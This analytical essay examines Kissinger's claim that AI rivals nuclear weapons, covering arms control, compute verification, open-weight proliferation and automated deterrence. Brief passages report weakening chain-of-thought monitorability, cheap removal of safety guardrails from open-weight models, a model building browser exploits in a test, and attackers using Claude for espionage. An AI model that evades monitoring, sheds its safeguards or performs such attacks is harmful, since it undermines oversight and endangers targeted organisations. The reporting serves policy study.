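# Henry Kissinger's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons

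## What Kissinger claimed and the Cold War experience behind it

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was an American political scientist and diplomat who served Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. In 1972 he helped negotiate the first agreements limiting American and Soviet nuclear forces. He took up artificial intelligence in his nineties and wrote and spoke about it often from 2018 until his death in November 2023, usually with co-authors. He came to compare it with nuclear weapons, which had occupied him for much of his career. He thought AI might change relations between great powers as much as the atomic bomb had, and that governments would find it harder to control.

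### The claim and its versions

In November 2021, Newsweek asked Kissinger and two co-authors, one of them former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, whether governments need to agree on norms for AI. Kissinger replied that AI would complicate existing strategic dilemmas and create new ones, and that it "could be as consequential as the advent of nuclear weapons—but even less predictable". Two years after Kissinger's death, Schmidt quoted the same words in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* to sum up his friend's view.

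Kissinger worded the sentence fairly carefully. He said "could", a year before the release of ChatGPT, and he compared AI with the advent of nuclear weapons, an event in political history. That event brought weapons able to kill tens of millions of people, along with new alliances and doctrines and an unusual caution between hostile governments. So a reader can accept the comparison without believing that AI will ever kill on the scale of a hydrogen bomb.

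Kissinger best explained what he meant by "less predictable" at a forum in Washington National Cathedral in November 2022. He said that nuclear weapons cannot start themselves based on their own perception of danger, and that they cannot pick their own targets. The columnist David Ignatius recorded the remark in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. Kissinger had already given a more concrete example in an interview for TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*: a commander tells an AI weapon to hit target A, and the weapon finds that something else fits the criteria better.

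Kissinger's language was stronger by 2023. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) called AI "in some ways even more terrifying" than nuclear technology. (Graham Allison is a Harvard political scientist known for his study of the Cuban missile crisis.) The earlier "could" is gone, but "in some ways" still limits the claim, and the article added that the differences between the technologies were "at least as significant as the similarities". Both men signed the article, so it is unclear which of them chose "terrifying". Kissinger spoke for himself at a charity dinner in New York that October, where he described a world in which "nuclear power is matched by the growth of artificial intelligence", according to the National Catholic Reporter (2023). He gave no reason for the stronger language, but chatbots had become famous in the meantime, which probably contributed.

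Some of the most alarming versions of the comparison come from journalists. Ignatius wrote that AI's powers could be "far more devastating than even the biggest bomb", and he did not attribute those words to Kissinger. But Kissinger did have mass death in mind. In the long interview that became The Economist's *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023), he spoke of machines that might one day "impose global pestilence".

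### The nuclear strategist

Nuclear strategy starts from deterrence, which means preventing an attack by credibly threatening harm greater than any gain from it. Kissinger entered the field through the problem of credibility. In 1955 the historian Arthur Schlesinger stopped him in Harvard Yard and pointed him toward the Council on Foreign Relations, a policy institute in New York. The Council's president, Michael Froman, recalled the meeting at *The Middle East, Cold War, and Emerging Technologies*, a Council symposium in Kissinger's honor. The Council hired Kissinger to do research for a study group, which led to his book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957).

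The Eisenhower administration relied on "massive retaliation", the threat to answer even local Communist aggression with an all-out nuclear attack. Kissinger argued that the threat would lose its force as the Soviet Union built weapons that could reach American cities. A president facing a small invasion in Asia would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war that destroyed his own country, and Moscow would expect him to do nothing. Kissinger proposed preparing for limited nuclear war, fought with smaller nuclear weapons, for limited aims, and under restraints that diplomats had explained to the other side in advance. A report he prepared for the Rockefeller family a year later made the same argument. It listed "the willingness to engage in nuclear war when necessary" as part of the price of freedom, as The New York Review of Books recounted.

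Critics quickly pointed out that two governments that have begun to use nuclear weapons on each other have no obvious place to stop, and that each would have to judge the other's restraint amid the confusion of war. Kissinger partly conceded the point, and in *The Necessity for Choice* (1961) he put more weight on conventional forces. One idea from the 1957 book lasted and matters for his later thinking about AI, namely that a limit restrains an adversary only if the adversary can recognize it.

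Meanwhile both superpowers were acquiring a second-strike capability, meaning forces that could survive a first attack and retaliate. They spread their weapons among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so that an enemy who destroyed one kind would still face the others. Kissinger and Allison cite a 1962 American intelligence estimate that even if President Kennedy launched a successful first strike, the Soviet response might kill 62 million Americans. When both sides have such forces, neither can attack without suffering destruction in return, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

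Kissinger told The Economist that when he joined the government in 1969, he still leaned toward seeking stability through American superiority. Then he had to study nuclear weapons, knowing that his advice might contribute to a decision to go to war. He remembered an estimate that such a war would kill 110 million people in a week. He began to ask how anyone could build a stable system on mutual assured destruction (MAD), and at 99 he still called it a paradox "which we haven't solved".

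MAD can hold on an ordinary day and still fail in a crisis. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first when war seems near. Missile defenses can upset that stability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The victim fires back the remaining 100, which is enough to wreck a country, so the attacker has gained nothing. Now suppose both sides have defenses that can shoot down 100 warheads. These defenses would hardly matter against a full salvo of 1,000, but they would stop all 100 that survive a surprise attack. Whichever side strikes first now escapes retaliation, and each government knows that the other can work this out.

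That is why missile defenses, which sound harmless, worried strategists. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. That year the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) also produced a cap on missile launchers, which each side could count from satellites. Gerard Smith led the official American delegation, while Kissinger bargained privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

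Both agreements were examples of arms control, meaning agreed or tacit limits on weapons or their use between countries that remain rivals. Kissinger and Allison mention one tacit limit, an informal understanding that neither superpower would interfere with the other's surveillance of its territory. Disarmament is a more ambitious aim, and Kissinger endorsed it only as a distant goal. In 2007 he joined George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn in a *Wall Street Journal* essay that supported a world free of nuclear weapons but treated it as something governments would have to approach by steps. In 2023 he told The Economist that total denuclearization was "not achievable in the present world, in any short period". These statements show that his practical interest was in limits. With AI he proposed limits without first calling for abolition, and told TIME that nobody could now eliminate the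 technology.

### Concepts first, then negotiation

Kissinger drew two lessons from this career that he repeated whenever he spoke about AI.

Kissinger told TIME that when nuclear weapons were new and he was a graduate student, worried professors at Harvard, MIT and Caltech met most Saturday afternoons to ask what to do about them, and "they came up with the arms-control idea". He is surely compressing events, since Caltech is across the continent from the other two, and the classic book on the subject, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control*, appeared only in 1961, when Kissinger was teaching at Harvard. But he has the order right, because academics had worked out why a defense against missiles could be dangerous years before diplomats put the point into a treaty.

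He thought it had to happen in that order because people in power have no time to think. In high office "you consume capital. You don't create it", he told The Economic Club of New York (2023). He said that so many problems arrive each day that officials learn to manage the bureaucracy and stop asking where they should be going. He therefore complained at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021) that the United States had nothing like the old seminars for AI. Schmidt, who shared the stage, added that the nuclear strategists had done their thinking after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that he wanted the conversation about AI to come before a disaster. The nuclear precedent was discouraging, since 23 years passed between the first Soviet bomb test and the agreements of 1972.

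Kissinger told The Economist that his other lesson from government was to use arms control negotiations so that each side could learn about the other's military capabilities and thinking. As an example, he recalled a discussion of weapons in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, said that his minister of production, who was in the room, would carry out an agreement. When Kissinger began to describe what the weapons could do, the minister had "a hysterical fit", and his colleagues took him out. They brought him back, but he had another fit when Kissinger resumed. Afterward the Americans wondered whether even Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, knew what Soviet weapons could do.

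This is weak evidence, because Kissinger was telling an anecdote about fifty years old and the conversation in it broke down. But veterans of SALT told a similar story about the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov, who asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet hardware in front of Soviet civilians. The Americans learned from such scenes that the Soviet delegates did not all have the same information, which no satellite could have shown them.

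Kissinger saw that this lesson might not carry over to AI. At the Council on Foreign Relations he praised arms control as a way for two sides to "educate each other", but he warned in the same conversation that a government that describes a danger to its adversary may teach the adversary how to create it. He had been blunter in 2019, when he told an audience at MIT that with AI "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons" (The Tech, *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration*, 2019). If that is true, educating the other side, which was the main benefit he claimed for negotiating with Moscow, would be a disadvantage in talks about AI.

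### How he came to AI

Kissinger's first quarrel with the technology industry was about search engines. Schmidt told Newsweek that when they met, Kissinger said his only problem with Google was that it was going to destroy the world. At the time, Kissinger feared that one private company would decide what information people saw.

Kissinger was introduced to AI at the Bilderberg conference, an annual private gathering of politicians, executives and academics. He was about to skip a session on the subject when Schmidt urged him to stay. The speaker described a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself and would soon challenge the best human players. The talk probably took place in 2015, although TIME dates it to 2016, as did Kissinger at MIT. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, his 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, Kissinger wrote that he had heard the talk three years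 earlier, some months before the program, AlphaGo, defeated the world's best players. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, before that year's conference in June. Bilderberg Meetings (2016) did not include AI in the topics it announced for that year. DW listed AI among the topics for 2015, and Digital Journal's *Never mind the G7 or Davos, it's Bilderberg time* named both Kissinger and Schmidt among that year's guests.

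He then organized informal seminars with technologists and scholars, and the *Atlantic* essay came out of them. In it, Kissinger compared the arrival of AI to that of the printing press and to the Incas meeting the Spanish, but he did not mention nuclear weapons. He worried that AI would misread human instructions, change how people think, and reach its goals without being able to explain how.

Kissinger made the nuclear comparison in his 2019 talks. At MIT, the journalist Thomas Friedman asked him whether his experience with nuclear weapons suggested a need to regulate AI. Kissinger answered that arms control had been a "theory of numbers" and that the transparency it depended on would be very hard to establish for AI. His grasp of the technology was loose. He marveled that self-driving cars inch forward at stoplights without instructions to do so, and The Tech pointed out that engineers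 either program this behavior or train the cars on human driving. But his point about transparency came from what he knew about inspecting missiles and did not depend on the example of the cars.

*The Age of AI* followed in 2021, written with Schmidt and the MIT computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher after a year of Sunday meetings. The book compares AI with nuclear weapons at length and argues, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo Australia, that if the United States and its allies halted their own work, the world would be less balanced and no more peaceful. The cathedral forum came in 2022. In 2023, the year he turned 100, Kissinger gave the interview to *The Economist* and published the article with Allison. He also said on television that year that he wanted to call attention to AI's dangers as he had once done for nuclear weapons, according to Fortune (2023). His last book, *Genesis*, written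 with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out in November 2024, a year after his death.

### The argument in seven steps

Kissinger never set his case out as a list. Pieced together from these texts, it runs as follows.

1. AI could have consequences comparable to those of nuclear weapons. This is Kissinger's own claim from 2021, which he and Allison sharpened in 2023.

2. AI is opaque. Kissinger used the idea in two senses that are worth keeping apart. Opacity of reasoning means not knowing why an AI system reaches its result, even when one has built it; he told TIME that this was "a totally new challenge". Opacity of capability means not knowing what a rival's AI systems can do, which was his concern at MIT.

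3. Inspectors cannot count AI as they counted missiles. That undermines verification, which is checking that the other side keeps an agreement. Nuclear technology "was large and could be counted", Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations. He and Allison wrote that the essence of AI is conceptual.

4. AI spreads easily, so proliferation (the spread of a weapon or capability to more states or groups) is harder to stop. Kissinger's own support for this was uneven. He and Allison wrote that AI was spreading too fast for lengthy negotiations, yet he also told The Economist that large language models cost a billion dollars to build, and that the world might hold only ten of them. The plainest statement is Schmidt's, from 2025. Schmidt pointed to open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

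5. AI acts faster than people can decide. An attack may outrun human analysis, Kissinger told TIME, which gives the defender a reason to automate the response and so to hand over a judgment that no one wants a machine to make.

6. AI weakens deterrence. A government deters with weapons that its rival knows about, and in 2019 Kissinger observed that states cannot simply "put on the table" an AI capability that they have to keep secret, as Gizmodo reported. Whether AI could also erode existing nuclear deterrents is something that he and Allison raised only as a question.

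7. The United States and China should therefore agree on restraints early, before either builds AI deeply into its security system. Kissinger and Allison thought the moment favorable because, in their view, only these two countries could train the most advanced models.

The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the argument before it. Great danger, high speed and weaker deterrence are reasons to want an agreement, but an agreement on something that nobody can see, count or contain may not be worth much. Kissinger and Allison's own account of the Cold War supports this objection: "Where it was feasible to verify what the adversary was doing, constraints emerged." By that account, two governments that cannot verify what the other is doing with AI should not expect to constrain it, however early they start talking.

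## Why he thought AI could not be counted, verified or contained

The seriousness of that objection depends on what the two governments cannot see. Kissinger did not clearly separate the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reasons from the difficulty of seeing what a rival's AI can do. Most of his examples were about reasoning, although verification is mostly about establishing a rival's capability.

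### Two kinds of opacity

One of those examples was AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that taught itself chess. It started with only the rules and played against itself for four hours, "or maybe twenty-four hours", as Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations. He said it developed strategies that no human being had used in two thousand years of chess, and he wanted to know what reasoning had led to them. At the same event, Schmidt described halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at MIT discovered by using neural networks to search an enormous number of chemical compounds. Kissinger interrupted him to say, "But they didn't know why."

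That is true in a narrower sense than he suggested. The researchers found that halicin kills bacteria by disrupting the electrochemical gradient across the cell membrane, but they could not explain in chemical terms how the network had picked it out.

Kissinger overreached further with his example of self-driving cars at stoplights. As the correction in The Tech made clear, he mistook behavior that nobody had programmed for behavior that nobody could explain. The training data may well explain what the cars did. AlphaZero is a much better example of behavior that is hard to explain, because it had no human games to copy.

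Kissinger also warned the Council that a machine could share its users' objectives but choose slightly different means, and that after five years there might be a very big gap between what people intended and what they got. Because the machine's reasoning is opaque, nobody would notice the first small deviation.

Since 2021, developers have gained a partial remedy for this opacity. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and a second model can read that text, monitor the first model's actions and block harmful ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, has tracked how well this works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties such monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. So Kissinger was right that AI reasoning is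 opaque, and the problem seems to be getting worse.

Not understanding how an AI system works is a different problem from not knowing what a rival has. DeepMind published AlphaZero's games, so anyone could see how well it played even if nobody could say why. A missile hidden in a forest presents the opposite problem, because its owner's enemies understand how it works but do not know it is there. Washington and Beijing would both like to understand their own systems, and could share some research on that without giving up much, but neither wants the other to know how good its systems are. When Kissinger called the other side's ignorance "one of your best weapons", he can only have meant ignorance of what your systems can do.

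The first problem aggravates the second in one way. A Soviet general could have given a truthful account of his missiles, but a government whose own engineers cannot predict what a model will do cannot make a reliable declaration about it, even in good faith.

### What SALT I counted

Kissinger's "theory of numbers" came from the Interim Agreement of May 1972, the half of SALT I that dealt with offensive missiles. For five years it froze each side's land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles at the number already built or under construction. That was 1,054 for the United States and, by American estimate, 1,618 for the Soviet Union. If they retired older launchers, the United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. The Americans accepted the lower numbers partly because they had more bombers and better missiles.

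Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that each side checked the other with its own intelligence, and no inspectors visited the silos. Because silos take a long time to dig and do not move, satellites could find and count them. Both governments promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide launchers from them.

But a satellite could not see how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone. During the talks the United States began to deploy the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads that could fly to separate targets. It eventually put 550 of these missiles in silos. They counted as 550 launchers but carried 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union followed, with up to ten warheads on its largest missile.

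Putting multiple warheads on each missile damaged crisis stability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and that destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys only 500 silos and has nothing left. With ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. Both governments had proposed bans on multiple warheads in 1970, but the American version required inspectors on Soviet soil, the Soviet version would have let Moscow continue testing, and neither was adopted. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what such missiles would lead to.

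He later seems to have remembered the period more kindly. He told a meeting of Nobel laureates that some arms control had been possible in the nuclear age, for example by controlling the number of warheads, and that AI had "nothing equivalent", according to Times Higher Education's *Henry Kissinger* (2021). His own agreement had not controlled warheads. Negotiators did so only later and indirectly. If a type of missile had been tested with multiple warheads, SALT II, signed in 1979, counted every missile of that type as carrying them, because each side could watch the other's flight tests.

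Nuclear weapons were countable only up to a point. Negotiators had to find a visible proxy for what they cared about, and they could choose badly. Lamberth and Scharre give an older example of a bad choice. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, but the wording allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915.

### Private, digital and fast

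In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison named three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of the bomb. AI is digital, and its use is hard to observe. It is also advancing and spreading too fast for long negotiations.

Kissinger and Allison were right that companies lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero report in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Kissinger and Allison feared that competition would make these companies give too little weight to national interests.

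They did not discuss how private companies' lead in AI affects the difficulty of knowing what a rival's AI can do. It reduces that difficulty, because companies sell what they build. A foreign government can often buy access to a rival country's best commercial model, test it for as long as it likes and compare it with its own, whereas the CIA could not buy a Soviet missile to test. Models that a company has not released stay hidden, as does anything an army has built on top of a company's model. Raschka (2026) compares published scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* but cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

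The second difference is harder to judge, partly because Kissinger and Allison did not apply it consistently. They called AI conceptual but also wrote that training the most advanced models took "mass computing capacity", which is physical. They wanted a national commission to recommend continuous assessment of the computing such training needs. Klyman and Piliero liken the advanced chips needed for advanced models to the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb, and point out that few countries have much of either.

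### Compute as the thing to count

Compute, meaning the chips and data centers needed to train and run AI models, is the obvious thing to count, as launchers were in 1972. Lamberth and Scharre explain that it suits the training stage in particular because training a leading model took thousands of specialized chips running for weeks. Even controls that let some chips through could work, because a cheat would need a great many to gain anything.

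Analysts already measure chips in "H100-equivalents", which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak operations per second divided by those of Nvidia's H100. The unit provides a common measure for different chips, roughly as the kiloton did for bombs.

Outsiders can also do some of the counting with satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI sites for the research group Epoch AI. They bought images of the site and examined its cooling equipment, since chips turn their electricity into heat. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they worked out how much heat each building could shed, and so how much power its computers could draw. The total was 286 megawatts across four buildings. They left out other buildings on the campus that looked nearly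 identical but had far fewer cooling towers. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a tower and another showed the blur of moving fans, both signs that the site was running.

Then they had to guess what was inside. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales, and assuming four months between sale and installation, they arrived at about 113,000 working chips. Together these have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee.

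This is impressive detective work, but the 90 percent interval around the estimate runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Suppose a treaty capped every site at 100,000 H100-equivalents. The best estimate puts Horinger under the cap and the upper end puts it well over, so an American president could neither accuse Beijing of cheating nor rule it out. Nobody in 1972 was unsure of the number of Soviet silos by a factor of four. For China as a whole the uncertainty has been worse. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, write that published estimates of the country's data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. (Their firm sells a more detailed count, so it has an interest in saying so.)

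Even a perfect count of AI chips would not show how they are used. The same chips can train a model to find military targets or to answer schoolchildren's questions, and a data center's cooling tower looks the same either way. ChinaTalk, which favors making cloud companies identify their customers, says that without that information Washington cannot know how China is using its compute.

The other gap resembles the multiple-warhead problem, because a limit on chips would miss gains in software efficiency just as a limit on silos would miss extra warheads in each missile. Programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. According to a figure cited by Lamberth and Scharre, the compute needed to reach a given level of accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. After those twelve halvings, the same result took about one four-thousandth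 of the compute. Negotiators would have to keep tightening the limit on chips, and satellites could not show them how fast the other side was making its programs more efficient.

Closing these gaps would require on-site inspection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, point out that in any such inspection the inspected side has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but what it reveals may also expose weaknesses that the other side can exploit. Satellites had eased this trade-off in 1972, because a photograph of a silo proved that the silo existed and revealed little else. The trade-off is severe with AI because a model, unlike a missile, can be copied by an inspector who has full access to its trained parameters.

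Lamberth and Scharre discuss several ways around this. Software might one day prove that a system obeys a rule without revealing anything else about it. But a government could still change the system after the inspectors left, far more quickly than it could build a missile. Devices that monitor the software continuously could catch such changes, but they could also cause a scare, for example if an army installed a routine update just before a war and set off an alarm in the rival capital. Builders could instead fix the permitted behavior in the hardware. Continuous monitoring needs technical advances and governments willing to accept it. It would also cover only the systems that a government had declared, so it would miss an undiscovered data center or a finished model copied to another site.

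Chips can be counted, so Kissinger was wrong if he meant that nothing about AI can be. But the number of chips is an even poorer guide to AI capability than the number of launchers was to nuclear strength.

### Models that nobody can recall

His case is stronger on containment, and Klyman and Piliero agree with him there despite their point about chips. Reactors, centrifuges and nuclear fuel are hard to move across a border unnoticed. An open-weight model is a file, so once its developer has published it, very little can stop its spread. Anyone who downloads it can also cheaply remove its safety guardrails with some extra training.

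Kissinger feared that AI would spread rapidly, but he also guessed that the world might hold only ten large language models. Cost helps to reconcile these views. Few can train a leading model because it is very expensive, but copying one costs almost nothing, so anyone can have it once its developer gives it away.

Estimates of the lead that a country or company gains by keeping its best model closed range from a few months to just over a year. Lamberth and Scharre found that open equivalents of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag has not shrunk steadily, since Meta's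 Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, gives a lag of about 4.4 months based on the length of task that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a wider gap in cybersecurity and ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open-weight models.

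These are different measurements, but three to seven months is a fair summary. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American atomic bomb, and almost eight decades after Hiroshima only nine states had nuclear weapons.

A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 attack six versions of the Firefox browser. The model built working attacks for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

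Models spread this widely partly because companies choose to publish them. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The leading open models come from Chinese and American companies, so the two governments that Kissinger wanted to bring together could probably prevent most new releases near the frontier if they agreed to. They could not take back the models already released, and new models could still be stolen or leaked. Meta tried to limit access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but somebody posted it on the message board 4chan.

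### Negotiating with something that moves

The third difference was speed. Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints in place before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 thought likely within five years. The SALT negotiations took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. According to Bogaart and her colleagues, the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter is doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold during a negotiation as long as SALT. Models change even faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about six months in 2026. A treaty that named particular models or capped the number of chips could be out of date before anyone signed it.

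The speed of AI development is a real difficulty, but it explains less than Kissinger and Allison suggested. Nuclear technology also advanced during negotiations. The first Minuteman III missiles, which carried multiple warheads, went into their silos seven months after SALT opened. This did not surprise the negotiators, since the United States had been flight-testing multiple warheads since 1968. Washington had time to stop but was reluctant to give up its lead. It also leads in compute today. By Epoch AI's count, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

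## Speed beyond human decision and the weakening of deterrence

The second kind of speed that worried Kissinger was how fast AI systems act once deployed. In May 2023 he told CBS that this would make AI "problematical in crisis situations" (Bove, 2023, *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*). He, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had explained why in the security chapter of *The Age of AI*, part of which Newsweek printed as *Machines Don't Blink* (2021).

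Kissinger and his co-authors thought AI undermines four conditions for deterrence. A government that wants to deter an attack needs a capability that its rival knows about, and the rival has to believe that the government would use it. The government also has to be able to tell who attacked, and its leaders need time to decide.

### A threat that nobody can show

Kissinger's remark that a state cannot "put on the table" a secret AI capability fits cyberweapons best. A missile still works after its owner displays it, but a cyberweapon can stop working once the rival knows about it. Suppose a country has an AI system that can shut down its rival's air defenses through a flaw in their software. If the country announces this, the rival will look for the flaw and fix it. Keeping the system secret avoids that problem, but then it may help win a war and cannot prevent one.

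*The Age of AI* also raises a problem of measurement. In a passage Gardels quotes in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, it asks when superiority stops being meaningful, and how much inferiority would matter if both sides used everything they had. Nuclear strategists could partly answer this, because once each side could destroy the other, a few hundred extra warheads changed little. Nobody knows when a lead in AI would stop mattering, so each government has a reason to chase any lead it can get. Kissinger made a similar point to CBS, saying that in earlier arms races "you could develop plausible theories about how you might prevail".

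Losing such theories isn't obviously bad. Kissinger's own theory of limited nuclear war was one of them, and it was dangerous partly because it sounded plausible. A government that cannot work out how it would win may be more careful. Kissinger seems to have half believed this. He treated AI as a reason for restraint in 2023, when he said that the United States and China were the kind of powers that historically ended up fighting, but that this was "not a normal circumstance, because of mutually assured destruction and artificial intelligence", according to Fortune.

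The argument also has a gap, because secrecy may make AI a poor deterrent without making nuclear weapons a worse one. Washington knows that China has nuclear missiles, regardless of what it knows about Chinese software. To establish that AI weakens deterrence as a whole, Kissinger needed to show that one of the other three conditions fails.

### Credibility and attribution

Deterrence works by influencing an opponent's decisions, and according to the security chapter, strategists have always assumed that the opponent is human. Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* quotes the authors' warning that an AI flying an aircraft or choosing targets follows a logic that may be "unsusceptible to traditional signals and feints". Its owners may not know exactly how powerful it is or what it will do, which makes promises of restraint as hard to believe as threats. Gizmodo's *Henry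 Kissinger Warns That AI Will Fundamentally Alter Human Consciousness* quotes Kissinger doubting in 2019 that a government could reassure the other side "even if you wanted to".

But automation could make the threat of massive retaliation more credible. Kissinger argued in 1957 that this threat was weak because a president might not carry it out. A machine that retaliates automatically removes that doubt. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may gain credibility because people have less control over them. This would be a bad solution, since the machine would also carry out a strike triggered by mistake.

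The third condition is knowing whom to punish. Kissinger said in 2019 that an enemy "may not know where the threat came from for a while". In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that attackers had used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations, with people stepping in at only a few points. Anthropic mapped the operation over ten days and attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state.

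So attribution can work even when a machine does most of the hacking. But the attackers made it easier by running their campaign through an American company that could inspect its own logs. A group using an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no such record. Kissinger's "for a while" was about right, and ten days is far too long for a president who thinks an attack on early-warning systems is under way.

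### Why each side might automate

The book's authors cared most about the fourth condition, time. To illustrate their fear with invented numbers, suppose that a country's officers need ten minutes to assess an attack on their command network, and that an AI-run attack can disable the network in two. The officers cannot respond in time, so their government lets software respond for them. A rival government sees or suspects this and does the same. Each government hands over the decision reluctantly, because the other might do so.

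Both countries are now worse off than when they started. A false alarm in either country can set off a response, the other country's software will treat that response as a real attack, and the exchange can go through several rounds before anyone reads the first report. In 2019 Kissinger compared the danger to the start of the First World War, when a series of logical steps had consequences that nobody expected.

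Kissinger and his coauthors called this the "drive toward automaticity" and proposed to moderate it. They conceded that defenses would have to be automated but argued that humans must bear final responsibility for using advanced weapons in a crisis. They wanted rival governments to agree on ways to allow more time for decisions when tension is high, so that people can make irrevocable choices at a human pace. They also wanted nuclear states to review their fail-safe protections against cyberattack and to compare their doctrines.

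These are sensible proposals, but the line between an automatic defense and an irrevocable act may be hard to find. A program that defends a network by disabling the attacking computers might disable some that also serve the rival's missile-warning system. A human can also approve a decision without really making it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, considers human control necessary but insufficient, because commanders under pressure may choose from options an algorithm has generated, and people tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment.

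In a talk described by Jaworek of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Schmidt was less worried about existing nuclear systems because they rely on floppy disks, which are hard to hack. But the United States is replacing those systems, and Schmidt said that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward".

### The night of October 24, 1973

The nuclear alert of 1973 gives an idea of what the authors wanted to protect. Kissinger is not known to have cited it when discussing AI, but he was at the center of it as both secretary of state and national security adviser. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on October 6. By October 24 the United Nations Security Council had called for a cease-fire, but Israeli troops were still advancing and had cut off an Egyptian army. That evening Brezhnev wrote to Nixon, proposing that the superpowers send troops to Egypt together and warning that if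 Nixon refused, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

At 9:50 p.m. Washington time, Kissinger tried to reach Nixon about the letter, which the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, had read to Kissinger by telephone. Alexander Haig, the chief of staff, told him that the president had gone to bed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. In his memoirs, Nixon instead recalled asking the two men to plan a firm reaction and suggesting that a military alert might be needed. According to a note on the letter, published as *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), it was received at 10:00. Kissinger and Haig discussed Soviet motives by telephone at 10:20, and senior officials met at 10:30.

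At 11:55 p.m., according to the U.S. State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, Kissinger sent a message to Cairo because he wanted President Anwar Sadat to withdraw the invitation that gave Soviet troops a reason to come. Around midnight, Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered American forces to DEFCON 3, a raised level of readiness, to deter a Soviet intervention, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. Nixon's reply reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m., and an Egyptian message arrived at 1:10 p.m. Brezhnev's answer also came on October 25. Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (1973) shows that it opened with a complaint that Israel was still bombing. No Soviet troops went to Egypt, and that day the Security Council set up a peacekeeping force without soldiers from either superpower.

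The American reply took seven hours and forty minutes, and the Egyptian reply came more than thirteen hours after Kissinger's message. American officials needed that time to argue about what Brezhnev meant, give Sadat a way out and write an offer to accompany the threat. Soviet leaders needed time to notice the alert and decide not to match it.

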